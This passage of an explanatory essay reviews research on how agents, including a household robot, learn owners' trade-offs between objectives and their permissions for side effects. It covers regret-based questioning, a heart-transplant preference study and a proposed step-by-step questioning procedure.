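If 1.67 and 5 rooms per object are equally likely, the moderate policy is 0.67 rooms worse than the fast one in one of the two cases, an average loss of 0.33 rooms. It is never worse than the careful policy, so the robot would ask the owner to compare moderate with fast. Information gain favoured comparing careful with fast.

A policy's greatest regret may not stay small when the list of policies changes. Suppose engineers add a policy that cleans 70 rooms and breaks 6 objects. At a rate of 1.67 rooms per object, the new policy is worth 60 rooms, and the moderate policy's greatest regret rises from 0.67 to 7.3. No policy now has a greatest regret below 6, so another question is worthwhile. The new policy beats the moderate one only at rates below 3.5, so the robot should ask whether the owner's rate is above or below 3.5.

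Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, therefore try to learn the weights themselves, accurately enough to use with policies that do not exist yet. Their method keeps track of all the weights that fit the answers so far and picks comparisons that quickly shrink this set. In simulations, it needed fewer questions than a minimax-regret method to reach the same accuracy. This is unsurprising because regret-based questioning deliberately leaves unimportant weights imprecise.

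Zilberstein and colleagues then asked 26 people to compare the results of imaginary systems for allocating donor hearts. The six objectives included years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. Unlike most people in the studies of comparison queries, participants expressed their own views, and they could answer that a pair was too close to call. They needed about 40 comparisons on average, with a range of 17 to 74. The learned weights matched 75.8 per cent of their answers to ten new comparisons. Most of the mismatches were near-ties, and agreement rose to 91.2 per cent when the researchers allowed differences of up to 0.1 in value.

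Language models that also read participants' explanations predicted the answers no better than a weighted sum did, which gives some support to using one. But the ten test questions had the same format as the earlier ones, so a bias caused by the format would have affected both sets. For example, two of the six objectives were transplant rates for different disadvantaged groups, and nobody checked whether merging them would change their combined weight.

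### Asking what the agent may change

An agent can also ask for permission instead of a rate. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The agent knows that it may change some features, called free, and must not change others, called locked. It treats the rest as locked until the user says otherwise.

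In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and the shorter of these also require moving one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile. A third box and another door are not on any route the robot would choose, whatever the user allowed, so it never asks about them. It also has no reason to ask about the first two boxes if the first door has to stay shut.

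The robot may interrupt the user once, with a question about a fixed number of features. For each possible question, it finds the set of permissions under which that question would lose the most compared with the best alternative of the same size. It then asks the question with the smallest worst-case loss. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, a faster algorithm matched an exhaustive search wherever both ran. Choosing the question carefully helped most when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant carpets, while random questions did almost as well when it could ask about nearly all of them.

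This method needs a safe policy to fall back on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) drops that requirement. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or knows that none exists. Suppose two routes go through the same door, but one then crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the user allows opening the door, and a 60 per cent chance each for crossing the carpet and moving the box, asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average. Starting with the carpet or the box, which are more likely to be allowed, takes 2.24, because permission to cross the carpet is useless if the door must stay shut. In simulations, the paper's fast methods for choosing questions needed close to the fewest possible.

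Permission is easier to give than an exchange rate, but it gives less information. An owner who would let the robot move a chair to clean 5 more rooms, but not to clean 1 more, can only answer yes or no. The method also does not suit the cleaning robot's breakages, because locking "unbroken objects" would rule out all three policies.

In the later paper *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let an agent choose how to ask as well as what to ask. The agent can request several kinds of feedback, including approval of single actions, corrections and demonstrations. It groups similar situations, asks more often in the groups where its predictions of side effects were wrong, and accounts for the effort each kind of feedback requires. In four simulated tasks, it caused about as much harm as agents with simpler ways of asking, or less. The feedback,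 which Anand and Saisubramanian assume is accurate, was again simulated or recorded in advance.

Language-model agents may also have to learn to ask users for clarification. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small tool-using agents on examples of actions to avoid, but none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request left it unclear.

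### What a set of weights can leave out

Keeping many weights protects the owner only if they include the right one. Suppose all the robot's questions involve at most 12 breakages, and the owner's answers put the rate between 1.5 and 1.9. The fast policy is best throughout that interval, so the robot calculates that the policy's greatest regret is zero. But if the owner's considered rate is 5, the robot loses 6 rooms' worth of value a night.

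Zilberstein and colleagues allow for small errors by trusting each answer only to within a margin. With a margin of 2 rooms, an owner who picks fast over careful has a rate below 4, instead of below 3.33. Including 5 would require a margin of 5 rooms, which would make most answers nearly useless. Asking in a different way protects better against a large bias, because the trade-off question brought 5 into the range.

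A side effect that nobody listed is a worse problem, because it has no weight for the owner to correct. If the robot's cleaning fluid slowly fades the carpets, no rate between rooms and broken objects will make it stop. Zhang and colleagues' rule would protect the carpets if their colour were one of the robot's features, even if nobody had asked about it. But they assume that the robot's list of features is complete and that the user understands it. Saisubramanian and colleagues rely on feedback, which would help only if someone noticed the fading and the agent's model could describe it. Drago and colleagues would learn the objectives from comparisons, but a person comparing two monthly summaries cannot react to damage that the summaries omit.

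Treating everything unknown as forbidden also has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that changes nothing without permission may not exist, or may seem needlessly slow to the user. In Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations, their agent's route cost was higher than that of an agent that ignored side effects, by 16 per cent in a box-pushing task, 36 per cent in a city and 75 per cent in a room full of vases. They describe the effect on the task as not substantial, which is hard to accept in the vase room. Whether 75 per cent is too much depends on how much a vase is worth, and the designers had simply given the task and the penalties equal coefficients.

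### A questioning procedure

For an owner who can answer only a few questions, the evidence suggests this order:

1. Fix the range of each objective in natural units, and show it with every question. Adding or removing a policy does not change it.
2. Ask about the trade-off in two ways. In one question the owner states a number of rooms, and in the other the owner chooses between two months' results. Keep both rates, and everything between them.
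3. Ask one of these questions again with an objective regrouped, for example with breakages on two lines instead of one. Widen the interval if the new rate falls outside it.
4. Repeat an earlier question, unchanged, towards the end.
5. Choose the policy with the smallest greatest regret, and use the next question to compare it with its strongest rival.
6. Stop when no rate in the interval would change the policy, or when the greatest regret is too small for the owner to care about.

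Suppose the owner states a rate of 4 rooms per object but, when choosing, gives up 6 rooms to save an object and refuses to give up 7. The interval is then 4 to 7. The stated rate is 5 when breakages are on two lines and 4.5 when the robot repeats the original question, both inside the interval. The repeat also suggests that the gap between stating and choosing is more than carelessness, though one repetition is weak evidence.

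The greatest regret is now 2 rooms for the careful policy, 1 for the moderate and 11 for the fast. The robot provisionally uses the moderate policy, and the careful policy is the strongest alternative. The robot shows the owner the conflicting figures and asks whether one object is really worth more than 6 rooms. If the owner settles on a rate between 4 and 6, the robot can stop asking. If the owner cannot decide, the moderate policy's regret is at most 1 room a night.

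Stopping once the policy has stayed the same for several answers in a row would be simpler, but it is unsafe if all the answers come from one kind of question, because a consistent bias also produces a stable policy. The robot should resume asking questions when it acquires a new policy or when someone reports a new kind of harm. Regularly asking the owner what else has bothered them would help find harms that nobody listed.

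Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure with people, and the support for its parts varies.

| Step | What researchers have tested | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, visible ranges | Fixed ranges with people choosing cars, in an experiment that also changed the weighting question | That they keep an agent's learned rate steady |
| Two kinds of question | That people answer them differently | That the considered rate lies between the two answers |
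| One regrouping | Using two groupings to estimate corrected weights for utility employees | That one regrouping reveals enough of the bias |
| A repeated question | None of the agents described here used one | That a single repeat gives a useful idea of random variation |
| Choosing and asking by regret | Simulations with error-free answers by Regan and Boutilier, and with noisy answers by Bourdache and colleagues | That owners would be spared as many questions |
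| Stopping when regret is small | The same simulations | That the policy is right when the answers share a bias |

Owners' patience limits how many questions a robot can ask. In Zilberstein and colleagues' study, people who gave up did so after 8.3 comparisons on average, and the procedure takes about six questions to estimate one exchange rate. The robot should therefore start with the rate that could change its policy. It need not ask about blocking until it has a candidate policy that differs from the others on blocking.
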